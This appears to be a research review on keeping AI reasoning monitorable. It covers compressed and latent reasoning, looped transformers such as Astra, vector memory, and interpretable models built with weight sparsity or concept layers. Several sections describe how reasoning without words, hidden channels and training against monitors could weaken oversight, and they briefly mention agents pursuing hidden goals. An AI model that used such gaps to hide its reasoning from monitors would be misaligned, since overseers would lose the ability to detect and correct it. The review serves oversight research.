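These results are weak evidence about the systems that most need monitoring. The models had 4 to 8 billion parameters and answered single questions, while a frontier agent may work for hours and write tens of thousands of words. The researchers considered a test in which agents pursue hidden goals during long tasks, but even 32-billion-parameter models couldn't complete the tasks reliably enough. A small model that has been told what its user thinks has little reason or ability to conceal it. A capable agent under a length penalty might drop the sentences a monitor needs, but nobody has measured whether it would.

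A developer may be able to restore some of the monitorability lost when reasoning is shortened. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) propose a further stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this with mutual information, the number of bits by which the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. Suppose a model answers "yes" and "no" equally often, so its answer carries one bit. If someone who reads the reasoning can predict the answer 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the reasoning has supplied the other 0.53. This training improved monitoring in a model whose reasoning had lost monitorability through compression. It needs no labelled examples or monitor, but it takes compute, so a developer who shortened the reasoning to save chip time would lose some of that saving.

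### Reasoning in vectors

Latent reasoning goes further and removes the words. The best-known early system is Coconut, which Meta built in 2024. After each step, an ordinary model picks a word and feeds it back in. Coconut instead feeds back the list of numbers from which the model would have picked the word. A word chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits, while a list of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold up to 65,536 bits. Nexairi Mentis' *What Is Neuralese and Why Should You Care?* relays forecasters' estimate that latent reasoning carries about 1,000 times as much information per step as text. Coconut could use the extra capacity to represent several possible next steps at once.

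A latent step on the 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 billion FLOPs, the same as writing a token, because the list still passes through every layer. The system saves compute only if it takes fewer steps.

Latent reasoning becomes expensive during training. When a transformer learns from existing text, every word is known in advance, so the chips can process all the positions at once. But the model can't compute a latent step until it has computed the one before it. With one latent step per word, a 10,000-word document would need 10,000 steps in sequence, and most of a large cluster would sit idle. A developer could train a bigger ordinary model for the same money, which is the main reason to doubt that scarcity favours Coconut's design.

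Researchers can partly decode latent steps, at least in small models. In one model that solved three-step maths problems with six latent vectors, they found the two intermediate results in the third and fifth vectors. Translating the vectors into words gave an imperfect picture, and the researchers had to swap vectors in and out to confirm what they stored. They also knew which numbers to look for, whereas a monitor watching an agent plan an intrusion would have no known answers to check against. The monitor would also have to test whether the model uses its latent steps at all, by removing them and seeing whether the answer changes.

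Some designs stay closer to text. Soft Thinking feeds a blend of words back into the model, such as 60% "tablets", 30% "pills" and 10% "aspirins", instead of a single word. Turing Post reports that it reduced tokens by up to 22.4% and raised accuracy by up to 2.48 points, though these two figures come from different models. It also reports that people can still read the reasoning by projecting each blend back into text.

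### Loops inside the network

Latent reasoning moved beyond research in September 2026, when The Information, a technology publication, reported that OpenAI's Astra was a looped transformer, in which a token passes through the same block of layers several times before the model writes anything. Kahn attributes the appeal to efficiency, at a time when business customers were complaining about their AI bills. Hidden reasoning also makes a model harder to distil.

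Kahn writes that looped models in studies matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90% less computing power, but doesn't give the models' sizes or say what the studies counted as computing power. Such a saving is hard to reconcile with the amount of arithmetic looping requires. Suppose the 8-billion-parameter model kept only 16 of its 32 layers and ran them twice. It would take up 8 gigabytes instead of 16, but each token would still pass through 32 layers and take about 16 billion FLOPs. Looping therefore saves memory, but it saves arithmetic only if the model then needs fewer written tokens or fewer layers.

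*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an online analysis, quotes an estimate that running a block twice makes a model perform like one with 1.38 times as many parameters. If that held for a model that ran its whole network twice, the model would need 72% of the memory of an ordinary model with the same performance, but 1.45 times the compute per token. A company short of chip memory might accept the extra compute, but one short of chip time wouldn't.

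The research record fits this reading. According to a literature summary in the same post, which an AI model wrote for its author, loop counts have gone down as models have grown:

| Model | Parameters | Loops |
|---|---|---|
| Huginn (2025) | 3.5 billion | 32 on average in training |
| Ouro (2025) | not given | 4 |
| Loopie (2026) | 20 billion, 2 billion active | 2 |

How hard a model is to monitor depends on how many steps in a row it can take between written tokens. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that Astra's depth by this measure was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A 32-layer network run twice is no deeper than a 64-layer network run once, and there is no obvious reason it should be harder to monitor. By this argument, the alarm was exaggerated, since every laboratory that adds layers also increases depth.

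The objection is that developers could increase the number of loops later. Adding layers slows training and fixes a model's depth permanently, but a looped model can run more loops after training. Huginn was trained with an average of 32 loops and later ran 64. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher quoted in the post, pointed out that Pachocki's statement would be true even of a model that was only using few loops for now. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told his followers that the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Other experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about competitors who would copy the technique and take it further.

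A good limit on depth is hard to choose. One proposal would call a model text-based if it takes no more than 100,000 sequential operations between readable words. GPT-3 takes about 400 per token, so a model that deep could loop 250 times and still qualify. Specialists in the theory of circuits told Geoffrey Irving, who is also quoted in the post, that a limit on depth achieves little unless it is very low.

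Kahn also mentions Prefix Sliding, which keeps the prompt and the last few thousand tokens of reasoning and discards much of the text in between. This seems less of a problem for interpretability, because the model has written the text out and a server could copy it to a log before discarding it. Ten thousand tokens of text take up perhaps 50 kilobytes, compared with the 1.3 gigabytes of cache that the developer wanted to free.

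### Memory without text

Agents that work for weeks need notes, and most now write them in text. For *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor et al., May 2026), AISI researchers interviewed 25 experts from companies, governments, charities and universities. The paper treats memory as a separate source of oversight. Investigators can read text notes after an incident, but they would lose that record if agents instead stored vectors or kept updating their weights between sessions.

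Scarcity can push developers toward either readable text or vectors. A 200-token note takes about a kilobyte to store as text. Rereading it takes the 8-billion-parameter model 3.2 × 10¹² FLOPs, which one chip can do in 8 milliseconds. Storing the note as vectors in a KV cache would avoid that work but fill 26 megabytes. A developer short of storage would keep the text, while one with spare storage but busy chips might keep the vectors. DeepSeek already stores compressed caches for days, but the server can also keep the conversation they came from. Interpretability becomes a problem when a system learns to write vectors that never had a text version.

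The experts disagreed over whether latent reasoning would take over. If it did, according to AISI, one of the strongest current sources of oversight would disappear. The argument for adoption is that laboratories are spending a larger share of their compute on reinforcement learning. There, a model already generates its attempts one step at a time, so latent steps sacrifice much less parallel work than they do in ordinary pretraining. The argument against is that larger looped models have so far used fewer loops, and that spending the same compute on a bigger ordinary model has usually worked better. The evidence for the argument against is stronger today, though almost all of it comes from models far smaller than Astra.

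The AISI researchers recommend that developers keep reasoning and memory in text where they can, and avoid training on the most informative channels so that models don't learn to make them look acceptable to a monitor. In a personal note on the report, Taylor judged present oversight decent, since people can usually catch an AI that deliberately misbehaves, but added that oversight may get harder.

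### Capability or thrift

According to 郑, AISI found in December 2026 that, without written reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the best earlier model, the figure was about 6 minutes. OpenAI's effort to save compute may have caused this increase, or the model may simply have got better.

Most of the evidence points to capability as the cause of reasoning without words. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) found that models which predict text better after pretraining also reason better without writing. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between the two. Every laboratory tries to make its models predict text better, and those with the most chips can devote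 the most compute to it. If this is the main cause, a company with unlimited compute would lose the chain of thought as a monitoring tool at least as quickly as a company with little.

Architecture may have contributed too. Pachocki and colleagues report that some changes to it improve unwritten reasoning, and *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* offers a way to guess the size of the effect. Its author's own research suggests that 1.3 times as many layers double the length of problem that a model can solve without writing. By that rule, twice the depth gives

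2^(log 2 / log 1.3) ≈ 6.2 times

the length, which is close to the jump from 6 minutes to 40. The match may be a coincidence. The author has little confidence in the exact figure of 1.3 and expects loops to help less than new layers do. Nor is it known how deep the earlier models were, since Pachocki compared Astra only with GPT-4.

OpenAI could settle much of this by testing Astra with different numbers of loops and comparing it with an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. Outsiders have asked for such data. draganover wants all frontier laboratories to follow OpenAI in publishing how their models' unwritten reasoning grows with their skill at predicting text. Redwood Research (2026), a safety organisation, wants companies to report regularly, with outside verification, how far their architectures allow models to reason or communicate without words.

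## Models built to be interpretable and what they cost

A developer would depend less on a model's written reasoning if people could read the computation inside the network. Two companies have trained models to make this possible. OpenAI published its method in November 2025, and Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, released Steerling-8B in February 2026. OpenAI's method multiplies the compute a model needs by at least 100. Guide Labs' method increases compute by less than a tenth and makes the model somewhat less capable, but it makes much less of the computation readable.

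### Training with most weights at zero

Each neuron in an ordinary transformer connects to every position in a token's list of numbers, so training can spread one concept over many neurons. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, removed nearly all of these connections. They trained small transformers on Python code, and in their sparsest models only about 1 weight in 1,000 was not zero. (A mixture of experts is sparse in a different sense, since it leaves most experts idle but has few zeros inside them.) Training works as follows:

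1. An ordinary training step adjusts the weights.
2. In each weight matrix, the software keeps the largest weights and sets the rest to zero.
3. The share of weights it keeps shrinks steadily over the first half of training, from all of them to the final target.

A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if a later training step makes it large enough. The researchers also set about three-quarters of the activations at each point inside the model to zero.

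Researchers put this effort into the connections because ordinary models are hard to read even when their features are known. Features share dimensions, so two that never occur together can still appear strongly connected. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes, discusses these "interference weights", which do nothing useful but look like part of a mechanism. Leo Gao, OpenAI's lead author, argues in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that zeroing most weights is a straightforward way to rule them out, but at "a terrible cost".

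### The circuit that closes a quotation mark

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small Python tasks to compare sparse and dense models. In each task, the model chooses between two ways to continue some code. One task requires it to close a string with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. Another requires it to track whether a variable is a set or a string.

They then searched for the smallest part of the model that could do each task. They gave every node, such as a neuron or one channel of an attention head, a switch. When the switch was off, the node always output its average activity, so it carried no information about the current text. An optimiser turned off as many nodes as it could while keeping the loss on the task at 0.15, which means the right answer got a probability of about 86%.

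At equal pretraining loss, the circuits in sparse models had about 16 times fewer connections than those in dense models. The quotation circuit needs only 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value.
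3. At the end of the string, the head finds the opening mark by its key and copies the value. A positive value produces a double mark and a negative value a single one.

The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them, so a person might be able to trace this mechanism without any test prompts. Other circuits are messier. One circuit decides how many brackets should close a nested list. Its main channels have 283 connections, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace it without knowing the task.

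The bracket circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. From this, Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. The same kind of input also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. Each of the three circuits they studied closely took about one researcher-day, so this work requires researchers' time as well as compute.

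### Why the zeros don't save compute

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. The sparse networks are 99.9% zeros, but current chips can't take advantage of the zeros to reduce computation.

Nvidia's H100 does most of its arithmetic in tensor cores, which multiply solid blocks of numbers at about 989 trillion operations a second. The chip's other units manage about 60 trillion. Nonzero weights scattered at random don't form solid blocks, so the software can either multiply the zeros on the tensor cores like any other number or skip them on units that are 16 times slower. The slower units were the better choice when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero. The chip can also skip zeros that follow a fixed pattern of two in every four, but this at most doubles its speed.

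Training a sparse network also requires some dense computation. In the rule of six, the two operations that calculate how to change the weights multiply one dense table by another, because any weight that is now zero might need to become nonzero again. Even if the other four operations took no compute, training would still take a third of the compute needed for a dense network with the same number of positions for weights.

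Gao and colleagues say they put research speed ahead of efficiency, so better software would help. Special chips would help less than one might expect, because they would need wiring to carry any weight to any arithmetic unit, and that wiring would take up space that an ordinary chip uses for arithmetic. The researchers think models of this kind are unlikely ever to reach the frontier, and they had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

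### Small circuits can mislead

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), a replication from Anthropic's fellows programme, used simple English stories instead of code and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But the search for a small circuit can produce one that the full model doesn't use. The replication's training code ran about three times faster than OpenAI's.

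In the clearest case, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him". The two names in the training examples always had different genders, so a circuit could choose the pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite of the second. When both names have the same gender, only the first rule gives the right answer. The full model got 81% of these sentences right, so it must usually have followed that rule, but many of the extracted circuits got almost none right. Circuit search also found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, in which the model had to write "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible version.

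These results count against the search method more than against sparse training. The replication also replaced disabled nodes with zeros, whereas OpenAI used averages, which gave larger and perhaps more faithful circuits. The evidence for OpenAI's quotation circuit goes beyond its size. The researchers checked their description of each node by hand, and the model did badly when they removed just the circuits.

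Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested individual weights rather than circuits. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule describing those places. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010, restoring it where the rule applies undoes 0.0008, and restoring it everywhere else undoes 0.0001. The rule's score is the lower of the fraction undone where it applies (0.8) and one minus the fraction undone elsewhere (0.9), so it scores 0.8. The pass mark was 0.75 on text that was not used to write the rule.

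By this test, 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model had a reliable description, as did 9.6% in a sparse model trained on stories. The figure was 1.5% for the story model's dense counterpart and 0.4% for Pythia-70M. Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no short description. Even a rule that passes the test describes only when a weight matters, not what the weight does.

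### Cheaper ways to get sparsity

Two follow-ups from 2026 get some of the benefit for far less compute. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from a model that someone has already trained. They replace each weight matrix with the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros:

*W* ≈ *A* × *B*.

Each column of *A* reads from a few inputs, and the matching row of *B* writes to a few outputs. Researchers can switch off each column-row pair separately, much as they would a neuron.

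Yan and colleagues did this for all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, then adjusted the nonzero values to repair the damage. The converted model reached a loss of 3.44 after 20.6 million tokens. A model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights took 2.9 billion tokens, 140 times as many, to reach 3.45. The two models' circuits were about equally good on two of four tasks, and only the converted model gave useful circuits on the other two.

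This sparsity is much milder, though. About 68% of the weights were zero, compared with 99.9% in OpenAI's sparsest models, and the researchers warn against assuming that every unit has a single meaning. They also tried the method on Qwen3.5-27B, but replaced only one of its matrices. The method appeals to a developer short of compute because someone else has already trained the original model.

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) keeps the weights dense and limits how many neurons can be active. Each MLP layer in the main model has 8,192 neurons, and only the 8 most active may contribute to a given token. To test interpretability, a language model described each neuron from passages that activated it, then used the description to sort new passages. It sorted 86.6% correctly, compared with 60.5% for neurons from a dense model with the same loss. Guessing would give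 50%.

That dense model has 1,024 neurons per layer, so the sparse one is eight times as wide. If the software skips the idle neurons, running the sparse model's MLP layers takes about four times as much compute. For each token, finding the 8 most active neurons in a layer takes 256 × 8,192, or 2.1 million, multiplications, and passing on their output takes only about 2,000 more. The dense layer needs 2 × 256 × 1,024, or 0.5 million. Four times is far below 100 times, but the model has only five layers and writes short children's stories, and its attention layers are as hard to interpret as those of other models.

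### A layer of named concepts

Guide Labs leaves the transformer almost untouched and changes what happens just before it picks a word. In the design that *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes, the transformer's final list of numbers for each token passes through a concept layer, which splits it into three parts:

final list = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder.

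Steerling-8B uses a library of about 33,700 named concepts. Most are subjects, from broad fields to narrow techniques, and a few cover tone or references to groups of people. Each concept has a strength between 0 and 1 and its own learned direction. The model also learns a larger group of unnamed concepts, without labels, to capture whatever the named ones miss. A penalty discourages overlap between the information in the two groups. During training, the software randomly drops the remainder, which neither group explains, so that the model learns not to rely on it.

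The model scores each possible word by adding up contributions from the final list, so the score splits exactly into the same parts. For example, if the word "milligrams" scores 6.0, the concept "medication dosage" could contribute 2.5, "patient safety" 1.0, unnamed concepts 2.0 and the remainder 0.5. If a developer removes "medication dosage" from this last step, the score drops to exactly 3.5. SAEs don't guarantee this, because the model being analyzed never used their features to compute anything.

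Auditors can also trace Steerling-8B's outputs to words in the prompt. The model was trained to fill in randomly hidden words, so it can handle a prompt with a word missing. An auditor can therefore measure how a score changes as a word in the prompt is gradually hidden. Ordinary chatbots aren't trained on blanked-out words, so their output when a word is blanked out is hard to interpret.

The last kind of tracing looks up training text similar to the model's output. Guide Labs indexed about 11 billion passages, which take up 808 gigabytes, and the system returns the closest matches. Because it measures only similarity, it may return a passage that closely matches an answer but didn't influence it. Citations in RAG have the same weakness.

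Developers can steer the model's output by adding or subtracting a concept's direction as it generates text, but simple subtraction has side effects. When Guide Labs subtracted a concept for academic publishing, unrelated words such as "breakpoints" became more likely, so the company now lowers the probability of only the words that the concept would have made more likely.

Concepts make up about 88% of the total size of these contributions, and the remainder makes up 12%. The 88% includes the unnamed concepts, so the readable share is smaller. Names can also be incomplete. As Guide Labs acknowledges, a concept called "sports" might carry hidden information about gender, and its contribution would still add up correctly.

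### Labelling 1.5 trillion tokens

The named concepts need labelled training text, and no suitable library existed, so Guide Labs built one in three stages. First, a 24-billion-parameter model tagged 44 million passages, producing 14 million different tags. Software then grouped these into 80,000 clusters (for instance, "missing pet" and "missing dog" belong together), discarded the incoherent ones and merged near-duplicates. Finally, the company trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to label the whole 1.5-trillion-token collection.

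By the rule of two, that last stage took 2 × (0.6 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹²), or 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOPs. If each tagging call used about 1,100 tokens, tagging took another 2.3 × 10²¹. Together, the two stages took about 5% of the 7.6 × 10²² FLOPs Guide Labs used to train Steerling-8B. Checking the labels took more compute, because language models scored over 38 million pairs of labels and passages. A developer who reused the library and the small labelling model could skip everything but the last stage.

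Labels written by a language model may sound sensible without meaning much, so Guide Labs also ran tests with people. Nine annotators saw only the words most typical of a concept and tried to label it. They found a recognisable idea in 55% of cases and mostly noise in 17%. In a blind comparison of 34 concepts, annotators gave the model's labels an average of 3.98 out of 5 and labels written by other people 3.50. The model's labels are therefore about as good as human ones, but some of the concepts themselves are vague.

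### How large the penalty is

The concept layer makes up about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters and adds roughly as much compute per token. The harder question is how much worse the model predicts text. Guide Labs trained ordinary and fill-in-the-blank models, each with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of compute. For each type it found the best model at four compute budgets and fitted

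loss = *a* × compute^α.

| Type of model | α without concepts | α with concepts | Drop in loss from 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.060 | −0.070 | 12.9% without, 14.9% with |
| Fill-in-the-blank | −0.053 | −0.072 | 11.5% without, 15.3% with |

The models with concepts started further behind in loss and caught up as compute grew. Guide Labs describes the penalty as a small, fixed offset, meaning these differences of 0.010 and 0.019 in the exponent α, but a difference in exponent makes the gap in loss change with compute.

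Models with concepts caught up with ordinary ones because the concept library stays the same size whatever the size of the model. The concept layer makes up 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but would be under 1% at the frontier. The trend should therefore not continue until models with concepts overtake ordinary ones. Steerling-8B had a loss of 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 that Guide Labs' best formula predicted from the small models.

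Steerling-8B's average benchmark score came within about 10% of that of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. This is encouraging, but those models also differed in their data and training recipes, so the result doesn't show how much the concept layer itself lowers performance. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated that efficiency improves sixfold a year. At that rate, about a year and a half of better recipes would make up for 16 times the compute, with or without a concept layer. To isolate the layer's effect, Guide Labs would need to train an 8-billion-parameter model on the same text without it.

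Guide Labs also has a stake in the answer. It built the model, the library and the measures of interpretability, and a large penalty would weaken the case for its product. OpenAI's researchers had less reason to present their method favorably, and they were blunt about its penalty.

### Why the prices differ so much

Weight sparsity constrains every step of the computation. It removes nearly all of the model's connections, so a much larger network is needed to recover the lost ability. A concept layer constrains only the last step, and the model can bypass even that constraint through the unnamed concepts and the remainder.

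If Steerling-8B answers the pharmacist's question about a maximum dose with "40 mg", the concept layer might attribute the number to "medication dosage", but that concept would presumably support "30" about as well. This method takes less compute, but it doesn't show why the model produced 40 rather than 30. The dense layers underneath determine that, and they are no easier to read than those of any other transformer. Guide Labs doesn't claim that people can understand the whole model. In OpenAI's quotation circuit, by contrast, people can trace every step from the opening mark to the closing one, but the circuit only performs a task that a few lines of ordinary code could do.

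The concept layer may still be the more useful of the two for control and auditing. A hospital doesn't need a complete circuit to find out which subjects influence a model's answers, or to reduce the influence of one of them.

### Bigger models were easier to read

Both companies found that interpretability improved with size, which puts developers short of compute at a disadvantage. Gao and colleagues made their models wider but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, so each neuron had fewer connections. The models became more capable and their circuits became smaller. But the chip has to store and process the added zeros, which takes more memory and compute. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a model with 10 million nonzero weights has 10 billion weights in total.

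Guide Labs measured how well its models detected concepts, how cleanly they separated named concepts from unnamed ones, how much of each prediction went through the concept layer, and whether each concept promoted words that fitted its name. All four improved with compute. Training directly rewards the first three, and more training usually improves whatever it rewards, so those gains are less surprising than they look. The fourth is better evidence because training didn't reward it. It depended mostly on the amount of training text, and Steerling-8B scored 3.77 out of 5 on this measure.

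With either design, a developer with little compute would therefore need extra compute for interpretability, and would get less interpretability than a developer that could train a larger model.

### Inspecting an ordinary model afterwards

The alternative is to train an ordinary model and study it later. For the 8-billion-parameter model, SAEs would take about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, as calculated earlier. Labeling their two million features would add 2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs if a 24-billion-parameter model processed 2,000 tokens of examples for each feature.

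The table compares the options for the 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 10 trillion tokens. It assumes 750 H100s, the limit for an unlicensed foreign data centre.

| Work | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|
| Train the ordinary model | 18.5 days |
| Add SAEs for every layer and label their features | 1.3 hours |
| Add a concept layer and label the training text | 31 hours |
| Train a weight-sparse model of equal ability | 5 to 50 years |

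The figure for the concept layer leaves out any loss of ability, and the figure for weight sparsity extrapolates a ratio from very small models to a large one. Even with a generous margin of error for both, a laboratory that can train an 8-billion-parameter model has enough compute for the SAEs or the concept layer, but not for weight sparsity.

Some tools take even less compute. Yan and colleagues needed a few thousand tokens to replace one matrix in GPT-2 Small with something readable, while the trained alternatives needed about a million. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do, and they built a circuit-tracing method that uses the neurons directly. If this holds widely, researchers could trace many circuits without training an SAE.

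The greater risk with these tools is that they find the wrong features. Korznikov and colleagues could test this because they knew which neurons their sparse model used. They trained an SAE with the right number of features and the right number active at once. It rebuilt the layer's output with an error of 3.8%, but the average cosine similarity between a real neuron's direction and the closest SAE feature was 0.465, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. An auditor who relied on the SAE's low reconstruction error would have had too much confidence in its features.

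As a compromise, OpenAI has also tried training a small weight-sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with components called bridges that translate between the two models' activity. When the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and passed the change across a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark instead of a double one. Gao and colleagues suggest training such a pair only on text about one worrying behaviour, such as deception, so that a developer spends the extra compute on sparsity only where it matters most. So far they have shown this kind of control on two Python tasks, in a four-layer dense model.
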